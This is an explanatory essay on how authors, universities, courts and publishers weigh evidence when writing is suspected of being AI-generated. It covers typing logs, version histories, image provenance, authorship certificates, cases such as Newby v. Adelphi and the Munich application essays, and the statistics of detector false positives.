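AI agents that operate a web browser can also type an essay into a writing program themselves. Zhu and colleagues trained a classifier to detect this automated typing. It flagged none of 17 people and caught 17 of 20 sessions by an OpenAI agent, but with so few people, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 16%. Claude Opus 4.8, given the same activity logs and no training for the task, caught 18 of the 20 sessions but also flagged one of the 17 people. Either method might miss a person who retypes AI text, since a human really is doing the typing.

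When Davalos and Zhang tested their classifier on a disguised form of pasting, it still caught 82.5%. They concede that careful retyping would escape any check that relies only on timing.

Rajesh Kumar, who worked on the studies with Kundu and Mehta, told Bucknell University that typing checks aren't ready to decide misconduct cases by themselves. "These ideas need to be tested in the wild," he said. The checks may be more useful alongside other evidence in supervised exams, as *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) suggests, because a supervisor can see whether the candidate is copying from a phone.

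Someone also has to interpret the record. Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, tested how well Duolingo's human reviewers judge copy-typing alerts. They attached fake alerts to 170 exam sessions that had already passed every security check, and the reviewers, who weren't told, watched the recordings as usual. The reviewers upheld about half of the fake alerts. Duolingo then told reviewers not to uphold an alert unless they saw suspicious behaviour in the video, and in a second round with different sessions they upheld 29% of the fake alerts. They also rejected 13% of real alerts, up from 9%, though some of those alerts may have been mistaken too.

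In the first round, reviewers upheld 82% of the fake alerts against Chinese test takers and 32% of those against American, Canadian and French ones. In the second round, the figures fell to 29% and 13%. Each group had fewer than 31 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the first gap is too large to put down to chance. The alerts had no basis, so the reviewers must have taken ordinary behaviour as evidence of guilt. A panel that looks through a student's version history after seeing a detector score could easily do the same.

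### Earlier writing and old publications

An author can also offer older work for comparison, as Emily did when a forensic linguist compared her film essay with her other writing. A match in vocabulary, sentence structure and typical mistakes supports the claim that the same person wrote both. It is weaker evidence against AI use than against ghostwriting, because someone can give a chatbot samples of their own prose and ask it to imitate them. A mismatch doesn't show much either, since people write differently in a lab report and a personal essay.

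Without an expert's help, an author can also run old work through the detector that flagged the new work. Suppose the detector flags 0.5% of human essays in general but three of a student's ten old essays. Its false-positive rate for this student is then probably nearer 30%. At that rate, a flag raises the chance that the new essay is AI-made only from 10% to 25%, and the student's denial lowers it to 8%. For a typical student, the chance after a flag and a denial would be 83%. The old essays should be of the same kind as the new one, and the test should use the same version of the detector. If the detector clears all ten, the test doesn't help the student.

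The author must also be able to prove that the old essays are old. A text that a newspaper printed before ChatGPT's release is almost beyond dispute, because libraries hold their own copies and few people used AI writing tools that early. For a blog post, an independent web archive is better evidence than the date on the page, which the blog's owner can change. An old date is evidence only for the version that existed then. If a publisher re-edits and reissues a 2015 novel, comparing it with the old edition shows which sentences changed.

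Each year, young writers have less work from before ChatGPT to use as evidence. Someone who started university at 18 in autumn 2026 was 14 when ChatGPT appeared, and a teacher won't learn much from comparing a degree essay with a school exercise from that age.

### Records for pictures

Photographers and illustrators often have better records than writers, because their tools save them as a matter of course:

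| Record | What it supports | What it leaves open | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera raw file, the unprocessed data from the sensor | A camera recorded the scene | Whether the scene itself was genuine, and what the photographer edited later | Anyone with photo software |
| Layered file from a program such as Photoshop | The artist built up the picture in stages | Whether AI supplied a sketch or one of the layers | Anyone who can open the file |
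| Time-lapse recording | The order and pace of the strokes | What the artist was copying from | Anyone who watches it |
| Signed camera data | Which camera made the file, and whether anyone has changed it since | Whether the scene was genuine, and whether the signing system has a flaw | Anyone with a Content Credentials checker |

A raw file usually contains more than the published picture, such as the edges the photographer cropped off and detail in the shadows. The frames taken just before and after it are also useful evidence, since a forger would have to invent a whole consistent series.

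Layered files and time-lapses are easier to imitate. Software can split a finished picture into layers or produce a video that appears to show somebody painting it. A file with rough sketches, abandoned ideas and messy layers is more persuasive than a tidy one. Ben Moran, whose painting a Reddit moderator had rejected, offered such a file but never got to show it. An artist who works on paper or canvas can show the original, with its pencil lines and corrections.

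Signed camera data are the hardest of the four for an ordinary person to fake, but they depend on the manufacturer. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could be made to sign a picture it had not taken. A signature can therefore lose its value as evidence later, through no fault of the person relying on it. Researchers don't seem to have measured error rates for any of these picture records as they have for typing logs.

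### What it costs to keep records

Muhlbauer reports that students on New York college forums now advise one another to document how they write and to prepare to explain their work aloud. The LaGuardia student offered to assemble version histories with tracked changes. Keeping a version history takes almost no effort, but *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship* points out that a full typing log can reveal deeply personal information. Condrey suggests rounding every timing interval in the log to 5 milliseconds, which blurs the fine timing that identifies a typist but barely affects pauses of a second or more.

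Zhu and colleagues asked 30 people to write in their system and another 30 to read its certificates. The writers gave an average of 3.73 out of 5 on questions about accountability, proof of authorship and anxiety, and some were uneasy about being recorded in such detail. The readers gave an average of 4.36 on questions about fairness and trust in the evidence. Their confidence is slightly worrying, because the study did not test whether they could tell an honest writer's certificate from one that a person got by retyping AI text.

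In *Process Tracking Is Not the Answer*, the education writer Potkalitsky objects to making surveillance a routine part of teaching. He would rather have students hand in drafts, planning documents, annotations and voice memos as evidence of learning, and explain how they used AI. This is a reasonable way to teach, and these materials are easier to keep than a typing log. But they are also easier to fake, so they would help less in a serious dispute unless the teacher had discussed them with the student at the time.

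Honest people who have no record are harmed most. If 80% of honest authors and 4% of AI users can show a version history, then 20% of honest authors and 96% of AI users can't. A panel that knows only that the history is missing should raise its estimate that the author used AI from 83% to 96%. But the estimate should stay at 83% for a student who writes by hand, works offline or has lost a laptop, because the record would be missing whether or not the student had used AI. An equally honest classmate who worked in Google Docs and could show the version history would be at 20%.

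In *The Problem With Proving You Wrote It*, the editor jadethehooman notes that writers may dictate a draft, translate it or develop it slowly over a week. A rule that accepts only one kind of record penalises people who work in these ways. Institutions can make this fairer by announcing before the work begins which records they may ask for, and by accepting substitutes such as handwritten notes or a short meeting halfway through. Davalos and Zhang would also require that students see the same timeline as their teachers, and that institutions measure false-positive rates for different groups before using any such tool.

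### Are "human-written" certificates more than testimony?

The Authors Guild, the largest American organisation of professional writers, launched a "Human Authored" mark for books in January 2025. To use the mark on a book, an author registers the book and signs an agreement stating that a person wrote the text. The agreement allows minor uses of AI, such as checking spelling and grammar. Readers can look up registered titles in a public database.

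The mark still rests on the author's word, since nobody from the Guild watched the author write. But it is better evidence than a denial after a flag, because the author makes the statement publicly, in advance and under defined rules, and the Guild controls the mark and can act against misuse. Like a sworn statement, it helps only to the extent that people who used AI refuse to sign.

The author's signature also can't cover changes that somebody else made, as may have happened with *Shy Girl*. A publisher that wants the mark to cover those changes would need the editor and translator to sign as well.

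Other certificates are based on a record of the work. Humanly's certificate contains the rules that applied, a log of the session and a replay, and the system signs key parts of it so that readers can detect later changes. This is better evidence than a promise, but it covers only the writing done in the program. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship* proposes a version that would keep the log secret. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A reader could confirm that the typing met the test for human composition without seeing any of it. The privacy is valuable, but a reader who can't see the log also can't ask the author about it, so the value of the proof depends on how good the test is.

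The Guild could strengthen its mark without recording authors as they write. Each year it could pick a small share of registered books at random and ask their authors for drafts, correspondence with editors and a conversation about the text. Authors would then know what to keep, and anyone signing dishonestly would know they might be caught.

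## How have courts, universities and publishers decided?

Judges have usually asked whether the university or platform that made the accusation had adequate reasons and treated the author fairly, and have rarely decided who wrote the disputed text. A student in New York won his case despite a 100% AI score, while a doctoral student in Minnesota lost his although the panel that expelled him did not rely on a detector. Publishers can generally drop a book without meeting that standard, and Hachette withdrew one over strong suspicions of AI use. The US Copyright Office generally accepts an applicant's own statement about who made a work.

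### What the judges had to decide

The side with the burden of proof loses if it can't prove its claim, and the standard of proof is how strong that proof must be. A university that accuses a student normally has the burden, and in the United States the standard is often a "preponderance" of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. If a panel heard 100 cases and correctly put the probability of AI use at 60% in each, it would find all 100 students responsible, and about 40 would be innocent.

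If a student then goes to court, the judge usually reviews the university's decision rather than investigating the facts afresh. The judge can uphold or overturn that decision without being sure whether the student cheated.

| Case | What the accuser had to show | What the court asked | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newby, New York, 2026 | AI use was more likely than not | Did the university act rationally and follow its own rules? | Student |
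| Yang, Minnesota, 2026 | AI use was more likely than not | Did substantial evidence support the finding, and was the procedure fair? | University |
| Two applicants, Munich, 2023 and 2024 | Typical signs of AI use, with no serious alternative explanation | Was the applicant highly likely to win the full case? | University |
| Tang, Beijing, published in 2025 | A factual basis for the AI label, reasonably explained | Did the platform break its contract with the user? | User |

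In England and Wales, students who have completed their university's procedures can complain to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, without going to court. The law bars it from overruling academic judgement, so it too looks mainly at whether the procedure was fair and the decision reasonable.

### Newby v. Adelphi University

Orion Newby, who is autistic, started at Adelphi, a private university on Long Island, in August 2024. He had joined Bridges, its support programme for students with autism and similar conditions. He wrote a paper on Christianity and Islam for a world civilisations course, with help from a Bridges tutor. The Supreme Court, Nassau County, set out what happened next in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026).

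Newby's professor, Micah Oelze, gave the paper a zero and met him on 20 November. Oelze wrote afterwards that Newby denied using AI but said he had used Grammarly. According to Newsday, Newby says he told Oelze that a tutor had helped him with grammar. Oelze reported him to the university the same day, citing a Turnitin score of 100% and adding that the essay "does not carry the voice that I associate with Orion". He recommended only a three-hour course on academic integrity.

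Newby denied the charge in writing. His parents had run the essay through two other detectors, ZeroGPT and Grammarly's, and both gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written. On 3 December the academic integrity officer, Michael LaCombe, told Newby he was responsible and had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or lose the right to register for courses.

The next day Oelze sent Newby an email that later decided the case. He wrote that he had expected LaCombe's office to examine the file and reach its own decision, but that the system seemed to treat students as responsible by default unless they objected again. He advised Newby to reply that he disagreed and that AI had not written the essay. Newby appealed, saying he had not been given a fair hearing or an adviser. Two days later LaCombe rejected the appeal himself, writing that a group of faculty had found Oelze's evidence sufficient.

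In July 2025 Newby petitioned the court under Article 78, a New York procedure that lets a judge review whether an institution acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules, according to the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's case summary, *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record* (2026). Judge Randy Sue Marber ruled for Newby on 28 January 2026. She found the accusation and the rejected appeal "without valid basis and devoid of reason", because Oelze's email had undermined the report both were based on.

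Marber also found several faults in the procedure. Adelphi's code of conduct promised students an adviser of their choice, and Newby had not had one. LaCombe had not considered the two contrary detector results, and he had ruled on an appeal against his own decision. Adelphi argued that a separate academic integrity code applied instead, but Marber held that the code of conduct covered the case too. She ordered the university to clear Newby's record and cancel the sanction, but did not order the tuition refund he had also requested.

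Marber did not rule on whether Turnitin's score was accurate or who wrote the essay, although the phrase "devoid of reason" sounds like a verdict on AI detection. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* went further than the judgment by reporting that the court had found Newby did not use AI. The law firm Steptoe understates the ruling by describing it as the denial of Adelphi's motion to dismiss. Marber denied that motion, but she also granted Newby's petition and ended the case in his favour.

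The email is fairly weak support for the strongest words in the judgment. Oelze described a procedure that surprised him and suggested what Newby might say in reply, but he did not write that he had been wrong about the essay. His surprise did show that he had meant to raise a suspicion for others to investigate, and nobody seems to have investigated it properly. The procedural faults are stronger grounds for the decision, and would probably have been enough without the email.

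The university should have addressed the two contrary detector results even if Turnitin's tool was the better one. Suppose Turnitin's flag made it 95% likely that AI wrote the essay, as in the earlier example with a 0.5% false-positive rate. Suppose also that each of the other tools correctly clears 95% of human essays but wrongly clears 30% of AI essays. Each tool is then about three times as likely to clear a human essay as an AI one. Two independent clearances would lower the 95% to 67%, or to 86% if the second tool repeated the first one's mistakes. Nobody gave the court such error rates, and the true figures could be better or worse for Newby, but a university can't tell how much the results matter without looking at them.

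Marber did not give Newby's denial or the tutor's help as reasons for the decision. The tutor might have been Newby's best witness. A tutor who had worked through the essay with him could have described how it developed, and might have explained why Oelze did not hear his usual voice in it. That evidence would have mattered more in a hearing about the facts than it did in court.

The ruling does not bind other judges, because New York's Supreme Court is a trial court despite its name. Newby's family also spent a six-figure sum to overturn an order to attend a workshop, though a second finding against him could have led to expulsion.

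### Haishan Yang and the University of Minnesota

Haishan Yang, a third-year doctoral student in health economics, took an eight-hour qualifying exam in August 2024. He could use course materials but not AI. The four academics who graded the exam suspected he had used ChatGPT.

Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025) describes the graders' evidence against Yang. His answers seemed unlike his earlier writing and contained ideas the course had not covered. The graders compared his answers with ChatGPT's answers to the exam questions and found nearly identical examples and phrasing, with exact matches in several places. They also concluded that he had probably used ChatGPT to draft practice answers.

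Yang replied with a 35-page denial and chose a formal hearing over accepting expulsion. An advocate represented him before a panel of five staff and students, and both sides called and questioned witnesses. The panel unanimously found it more likely than not that he had used AI, and ordered his expulsion. He lost an internal appeal.

According to Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, the panel relied on the graders' ability to recognise AI writing rather than on AI-detection evidence. It also pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistencies in Yang's testimony. His own account therefore counted against him, which is a risk of giving detailed testimony, because a panel can check the details against each other. Inconsistency is a reasonable ground for doubt, but people under pressure also misremember honest work,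 as the chatbot experiment by Zindulka and colleagues showed.

The matches with ChatGPT are hard to weigh because two answers to the same exam question, both drawing on standard material, will share some phrases. Their strength as evidence depends on how often an honest candidate's answer would match ChatGPT's as closely. Comparing ChatGPT's output with other candidates' answers would give some idea of this. Several exact matches of long, unusual phrases would be strong evidence, while matches of stock phrases would be weak.

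Yang's advocate tried to challenge this evidence by generating new ChatGPT answers during the hearing. The chair stopped the demonstration because the committee "does not create new evidence" at that stage. The rule is an understandable way to keep a hearing in order, but it prevented the panel from seeing how much ChatGPT's answers vary between attempts. An accused author who wants to make this point should run the comparison beforehand and submit the results as an exhibit.

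A federal court dismissed Yang's lawsuit against university officials on 31 October 2025. It found that he had received detailed notice, an advocate, an appeal and a full chance to present evidence. It also found that judges should intervene in academic discipline only in "truly egregious and extraordinary" circumstances, and held that his complaints about procedure came too early because he had not exhausted his remedies under state law. The dismissal was without prejudice, so he could sue again.

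The Minnesota Court of Appeals then upheld the expulsion on 2 February 2026. Yang objected that the panel had limited his cross-examination and admitted unreliable material, including an AI-probability score, and that the university had not given him a link to some of the AI-generated evidence until the end of the hearing. The judges replied that he had known about the AI evidence and the charges for months. They asked only whether substantial evidence supported the finding, a much easier test to meet than proving the charge again, and concluded that it did.

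Yang has also pursued the dispute under Minnesota's data law. According to a state document, he alleged in a complaint that false statements had entered his conduct record. Some of his lawsuits were still open in February.

LaCombe decided Newby's case on paper and then decided the appeal, whereas Yang had months to prepare and could question his accusers. Yang also faced several kinds of evidence that did not depend on a detector. These differences explain the two outcomes better than how convincingly each student denied the charge.

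### Two application essays in Munich

German courts apply a rule that can leave the author with most of the burden of proving authorship. One master's programme at the Technical University of Munich requires applicants to submit an essay in English of 1,500 to 2,000 words. The university excluded two applicants over suspected AI use, and both asked the city's administrative court for provisional admission.

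In *Kein Zugang zu Masterstudium* (2023), the Munich Administrative Court (VG München) placed the burden of proof on the university but allowed it to use prima facie proof. The university must show facts that, by common experience, typically mean that someone cheated. It then wins unless the applicant shows why the circumstances make another explanation a serious possibility, not merely a conceivable one.

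Software marked 45% of the 2023 applicant's essay as very probably AI-written. Two experienced examiners then read it and found it unusually short, dense and well structured, in polished English with no spelling mistakes. They had ChatGPT write an essay on the same topic, and its structure was strikingly similar. The essay from the applicant's previous application, a year earlier, used simpler vocabulary and was repetitive.

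He objected that the examiners were accusing him of writing too well. He also said that the unmarked passages were equally polished, and that ChatGPT could not supply scholarly references at the time. The judges answered that they did not need to decide how reliable the software was, because the university had relied on the examiners and the score had only prompted them to look. They added that the software might leave some AI text unmarked to keep its error rate down, and that using AI for the prose was a violation wherever the references came from.

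The applicant had an excellent bachelor's grade and had spent five months at an American university. The court accepted that this could explain a very good essay, but not one that stood out so far from the other applicants' essays. He did not explain why he had improved so much since the previous year, and this seems to have counted heavily against him.

Schlotfeldt and Brelle (2026), in *KI-Einsatz in Prüfungen*, a review of German rulings from Hamburg, doubt that earlier work is a fair comparison. They argue that any examination is a snapshot, and that candidates have no duty to prove the many things that can affect their performance. This is a good objection to treating an improvement as proof of cheating, since a student who was not admitted has good reason to spend the next year improving their English. But that student could describe what they did, and the 2023 applicant apparently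 didn't.

In VG München's *Erfolgloser Eilantrag auf Zulassung zu einem Masterstudiengang* (2024), the university made nearly the opposite argument. Software had marked 71% of the other applicant's essay about using AI to make the energy supply more sustainable. The marked passages were flawless, while the unmarked ones contained repeated words, singular and plural errors, German turns of phrase and the spelling "united Kingdom". The applicant complained that the university was now treating human mistakes as a sign of AI. The judges replied that cheating need not look the same in every case.

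They were right that some cheats submit a uniformly polished essay and others a patchwork. But evenness and unevenness are both common in honest work too, so each is weaker evidence of AI use. The contrast between passages is also weak evidence because detectors tend to mark smooth, predictable prose. The marked passages would probably read more smoothly than the rest even in an essay that a person wrote alone. The applicant similarly argued that a human check should work without the software's markings.

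The evidence about dates was more independent of the detector. AI programs of the time had little information about events after September 2021. In the essay, the clumsy passages tended to use examples from 2023 sources, while a passage with an example from a 2019 source had the smooth structure typical of AI. Detectors don't measure the age of sources, so a detector could not have created this pattern. The court called it a particularly weighty anomaly, and the applicant offered no explanation.

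The applicant relied mainly on his record. He had taken a three-year degree in English, graduated in the top 1% of his year and earned the highest possible writing score on an admissions test. This may have hurt him, because the judges expected such a good writer to write well throughout. He also reported that another detector had found nothing suspicious. Adelphi should have considered this kind of evidence in Newby's case, but here the judges set it aside because the university's decision rested on human judgement.

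The judges also gave little weight to his statement that he had written the essay alone. They reasoned that this could explain mistakes in general, but not why the mistakes clustered in some passages. When applying, he had ticked a box to confirm that he had used no undisclosed AI tools, and the judges treated this as the declaration he had broken rather than as evidence for him. They noted that he had produced no file versions showing how the essay developed and nothing to document his research.

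The court put great trust in the examiners. Their department had assessed about 1,850 essays since 2022. Since it began using the software, 10% to 15% of essays had scored above 30%, and the examiners had agreed with the software in nearly all of those cases. The judges took this as evidence of the examiners' experience. It could also mean that the examiners found what the software had led them to expect, as Duolingo's reviewers did when they upheld about half of the fake alerts researchers had planted. Nobody had tested the Munich examiners on essays known to be written by humans.

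Both rulings were provisional. Provisional admission would have given the applicants most of what they wanted from a full trial, so they had to show that they were highly likely to win at trial. An author with a moderately good case would fail that test.

### Authors who could not explain their work

German courts have since applied the same reasoning to cases where the author's explanations fell short. Schlotfeldt and Brelle summarise several of these cases. In November 2025 the higher administrative court of North Rhine-Westphalia ruled against a schoolgirl whose mathematics exam had raised suspicion without the use of a detector. Although her earlier work was weak, she had reached correct answers by methods the class had not learned, and she had left out steps. A chatbot given a photograph of the questions produced very similar solutions.

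A week after the exam, the pupil could not explain her answers to her teacher. She also couldn't enter a degree sign on her calculator, which the solution required, though she said she had managed it during the exam. The court held that a school doesn't have to catch a pupil in the act. More than half of the required work was affected, so she received the lowest grade and did not get her school qualification.

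Failing to explain one's own work is weaker evidence than the court assumed, because research found that a third of introductory programming students struggled to explain code they had apparently written. The calculator step is stronger evidence, because she could hardly have reached the answer without it. A panel can learn more by asking an author to repeat a necessary step than by asking for a general explanation.

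In February 2026 the administrative court in Kassel upheld findings against two students, one over a bachelor's thesis in computer science and the other over a term paper in administrative law. Their universities had failed both and barred them from trying again. The judges listed signs of AI writing, such as constant praise for neutral subject matter and repeated summaries. They also pointed to a striking gap between what the students had written and what they could say aloud. One student had struggled to understand the assignment and then quickly produced nearly complete work.

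The Kassel court allowed both students to appeal because the issues were of fundamental importance. As of 21 April 2026, Schlotfeldt and Brelle did not know whether either student had appealed.

A court in Darmstadt took the same approach to one of its own experts in November 2025. It had commissioned a medical opinion for a civil case about an accident and suspected that AI had written most of the 14 pages. The judges noticed strings of sentences that opened the same way, generic summaries of the file and abrupt changes of style. The expert had not examined the claimant and had described the accident incorrectly. When the court asked, he did not confirm that he had written the report himself. The judges refused to use it and cut his fee to zero. His failure to confirm authorship counted against him, though he could easily have explained how he had worked.

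In some cases, an admission settles whether AI was used. In VG Hamburg (2025), a pupil told his class teacher that he had used ChatGPT for a reading diary in English. The dispute was then about whether this was allowed, and the court held that using generative AI in graded work is deception unless the teacher has expressly allowed it. A pupil who assumes that anything not forbidden is permitted could therefore admit AI use believing he had done nothing wrong.

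### A post on a Beijing platform

A user named Tang posted just over 200 Chinese characters of advice on an online platform. The platform decided that the post contained unlabelled AI content, hid it and banned him from posting for a day. Tang said he had not used AI, lost an appeal to the platform and sued for breach of contract. The Beijing Internet Court explains its reasoning in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of its notable AI cases.

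The judges agreed that the platform could check posts for AI content, because its labelling rule was part of the agreement with its users. They also said that a user should normally offer some initial evidence of human authorship, such as drafts, originals or source files. But Tang had written the post on the spot, so it was unreasonable to expect such evidence.

The platform controlled both the detector and the decision, so the court required it to prove its claim or give a reasonable explanation. It submitted registration details for its algorithm, but the judges could not tell whether these were relevant to the dispute. Its human reviewers had looked for very obvious signs of human emotion, a test the court found neither scientific nor persuasive. The court ruled that the platform had punished Tang without a factual basis and ordered it to restore the post and delete the violation from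 its records. The platform appealed but then withdrew the appeal, so the ruling took effect.

As in Newby's case, the court did not decide who had written the text. Tang's denial was enough because the platform had produced nothing he needed to rebut. The ruling also treats missing records sensibly, since a lack of records is weak evidence against a person who writes a short post quickly but stronger evidence against an applicant who works on an essay for weeks, as in Munich.

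The case may have limited influence. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* explains that such "typical cases" guide other courts without binding them, and that China's highest court had endorsed some cases in the collection but not this one.

### *Shy Girl*

Publishers decide under their contracts and with concern for their reputations, usually without a hearing. The best-known example is Hachette's cancellation of Mia Ballard's *Shy Girl*. The case against the book included reader complaints, evidence from the New York Times and a detector score of 78% AI. Hachette acted on suspicion, without claiming proof.

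Ballard said the person who had edited the book had used AI without disclosing it. This could be completely true and defend her own conduct, but she came close to conceding that the flag was right, because she accepted that AI had altered the text. A university would have to ask whether Ballard had cheated, but a publisher deciding whether to sell the novel may care more about what is in it.

The score could also have more than one explanation. If the detector judged whole segments at a time, as Pangram does, a novel in which an editor had AI rewrite a few sentences on most pages might have received the same high score as one drafted mostly by a chatbot.

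The manuscript Ballard gave the editor could help distinguish these explanations. If a dated copy showed few signs of AI and the published version showed many, her account would be much more believable. Her messages with the editor about the edits would also help. But Ballard declined to explain how the editing was done.

The readers' complaints, the detector score and the newspaper's evidence all suggested AI use before Hachette acted, so it is hard to say which mattered most. They also weren't fully independent, because the complaints and the score were both based on the same prose. Ballard's statement explained the suspicion but didn't remove it. *Wild Horse Country*'s author offered far more evidence and still left her agent with doubts. A publisher or agent who fears for a book's reputation may drop it even if the author is probably telling the truth.

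### The Copyright Office takes the applicant's word

American copyright protects only what a person created, so an applicant who registers a book or picture with the US Copyright Office must say who made it. Since March 2023 the Office has asked applicants to disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial and to describe what they contributed themselves. Its examiners don't routinely investigate these statements and generally accept them unless something in the application or the Office's own records contradicts them.

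Applicants certify that the statement is correct, and knowingly lying about an important fact can bring a fine of up to $2,500. A court can also disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly included false information that would have led the Office to refuse it. If the author registers within five years of publication, a court treats the facts on the certificate as true, so anyone who disputes the author's account must produce evidence against it.

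This is a reasonable way to handle a very large number of applications, most of which nobody disputes. A false statement also does limited harm at first, since the author gains little from the certificate until a dispute reaches court, where an opponent can challenge it. But a university that has received a flag already has a reason to doubt the author and must decide before it awards a grade.

The Office stops relying on an applicant's word when evidence contradicts it. In 2022 it registered *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kris Kashtanova, and then learned from Kashtanova's social media posts that the image generator Midjourney had made the pictures. Kashtanova's lawyer argued that the artist had guided the program closely enough to count as the author. In February 2023 the Office cancelled the certificate and issued a narrower one covering the text and the arrangement of words and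 pictures, but not the individual images. The evidence against the original registration came from Kashtanova, and no detector was involved.

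## Is a detector's score alone ever enough to penalise someone?

Most universities and public bodies that have published advice on this say no, and so does Turnitin, which sells a detector. Their usual reason, that detectors make mistakes, is weak by itself because panels already accept evidence that is probably less reliable than the best detectors. Stronger reasons are that a score doesn't show whether the author broke a rule, the detector's average error rate may not apply to that author, and a panel can usually learn more by asking the author.

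### The argument for penalties based on a score

The argument for allowing such penalties has four steps:

1. A university may penalise a student once misconduct is more likely than not.
2. A flag from a very accurate detector makes misconduct far more likely than not.
3. Panels already rely on other evidence that is less accurate, or whose accuracy nobody has measured.
4. Students who get away with using AI harm classmates who did the work themselves.

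Jabarian and Imas provide good support for the claim about accuracy, but they don't recommend automatic penalties. For education, they advise a strict cap on false positives, so that detectors would rarely flag students who only used AI to correct their grammar. A stricter cap means detectors miss more AI text, but even with false positives capped at 1 in 10,000, Pangram missed only about 1% of the text from most of the AI models they tested.

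However, their data can't test a cap that strict. They had 1,992 human passages, so a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of about 0.15%. A university that wanted 95% confidence that a tool met a 0.5% cap would need about 600 old essays, none of them flagged. For a 0.1% cap it would need 3,000, and another 3,000 for each group it wanted to check separately, such as students writing in a second language.

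The comparison with other evidence is persuasive, because human judgement can be unreliable too. The panel that expelled Haishan Yang relied on graders' ability to recognise AI writing, and the Munich court trusted examiners whom nobody had tested on essays known to be human. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* (2025) cites a study in which experienced teachers identified only 38% of AI-written essays, and another in which markers missed 94% of exam answers written entirely by AI. These figures measure missed AI use, not false accusations, but they give little reason to trust a marker's instinct. Sydney accepts neither instinct nor a score as sufficient evidence, which is at least consistent and easier to defend than a rule that excludes scores but admits hunches.

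Undetected AI use is unfair to honest students, and some opponents of detectors admit that their position allows it. Future Campus' *AI Detection Flaws Reviewed* quotes one conceding that "in many cases, students can use AI to avoid learning" and universities can't act. But penalising students on scores alone would help their honest classmates less than this suggests. When Jabarian and Imas ran AI text through a "humanizer", GPTZero missed about half of it or more in most genres, though Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages. With a tool like GPTZero, a score-only rule would mainly punish students who hadn't disguised their AI text.

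The second step is also uncertain, because a flag can be correct without any misconduct by the student. That uncertainty is small in an exam that bans AI completely, like Yang's, but in a course that permits AI for editing, a score isn't enough to decide the case.

### A million essays

Critics object that even a tiny error rate produces many false accusations at scale. Suppose universities check a million essays, AI wrote 100,000 of them, and the detector catches 90% of those:

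| False-positive rate | Honest essays flagged, if people wrote all million | Honest essays flagged, if people wrote 900,000 | Share of all flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 1% |
| 1 in 200 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 4.8% |

Pangram advertises the first of these rates. The second is roughly the highest rate that the admissions essays suggest for Pangram's "AI" verdict, and the third is Jabarian and Imas's 0.5% cap.

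Penalising 4,500 innocent people would be a serious wrong, but that number alone isn't enough to conclude that punishing everyone flagged is worse than the alternatives. Under the usual standard of proof, 40 of every 100 punished students can be innocent. If everyone flagged were punished, at a 1 in 200 false positive rate, about five of every 100 punished students would be innocent.

Bassett and colleagues argue that a score can never meet the more-likely-than-not standard, because nobody knows what share of papers AI wrote. In their example, a detector catches 90% of AI papers and flags 1% of human ones, and the chance that a flag is right ranges from 47.6% to 97.5%, depending on that share. The arithmetic is correct, but a panel doesn't need to know the share exactly. With that detector, a flag is more likely right than wrong whenever AI wrote more than about 1.1% of the papers. If the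 detector flagged only 0.1% of human papers, the threshold would be about one paper in 900. Few courses with unsupervised essays can now be below that.

A better objection is that "more likely than not" treats punishing an innocent student as no worse than clearing a guilty one. If it is r times as bad, a panel should punish only when

p / (1 − p) > r

where p is the probability of guilt. The 18th-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Setting r at 10 means that p must exceed 91%.

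In the table, a flag from a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 200 gives odds of 20 to 1 that the work is AI-made, which is enough for a penalty. A denial as strong as those of John Grady's pupils would cut the odds to 5 to 1, which is too low. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the same denial would cut the odds from 100 to 1 to 25 to 1, which is still enough. On these numbers, a score from the very best detectors can justify a penalty, provided that the average error rate applies to the student in question.

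### One student's error rate

A detector's average false positive rate may not apply to a particular student. Suppose a detector flags 0.1% of human essays. If every student is equally at risk, an honest student who submits 40 essays during a degree has about a 4% chance of being flagged at least once. Now suppose all the errors fall on one student in 100, whose honest essays are flagged 10% of the time. The average is still 0.1%, but this student has a 98.5% chance of at least one false flag, and the other 99 have no risk. If the average rate implies a 99% probability that AI wrote a flagged essay, the probability for this student's flagged essay is only about 50%.

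Some students seem to attract repeated errors. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes a case from the student ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). A university penalised an autistic student over a flagged essay and later cleared them. The same software had flagged an earlier essay, which the university had accepted as the student's own. Aformeziem also cites the 61% error rate for second-language essays, a figure for the tools of early 2023.

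The chance that a detector will wrongly flag a person's writing can also change over time. In *The Question of AI Detection*, Kelly Webb-Davies describes a colleague at Oxford, a neurodivergent non-native speaker, who used ChatGPT for two years to learn academic phrasing. The detector Winston AI scored her earliest essay 0% AI. As her English improved, the scores on essays she had written herself rose, until the tool flagged one as significantly AI-generated. This is one person's experience with one tool, but other learners who study chatbots' phrasing could run into the same problem.

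Error rates may also shift with each new release of a chatbot or detector. The University of Kentucky (2026) warns that detectors' effectiveness can change in much less than a semester, and James Cook University's *Researchers warn AI detection tools unfit for student assessment* gives this as a reason for not buying one. New chatbots mostly cause detectors to miss more AI text, which weakens a flag less than it might seem. If a new chatbot cut the share of AI essays caught from 90% to 45%, the odds that a flagged essay was AI-made would fall from 100 to 1 to 50 to 1, at the false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Updates to the detector are more worrying, because they can change which human essays it flags. Jabarian and Imas recommend regular public audits, like the stress tests that regulators run on banks, so that institutions can reset their thresholds.

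### Can the accused answer a score?

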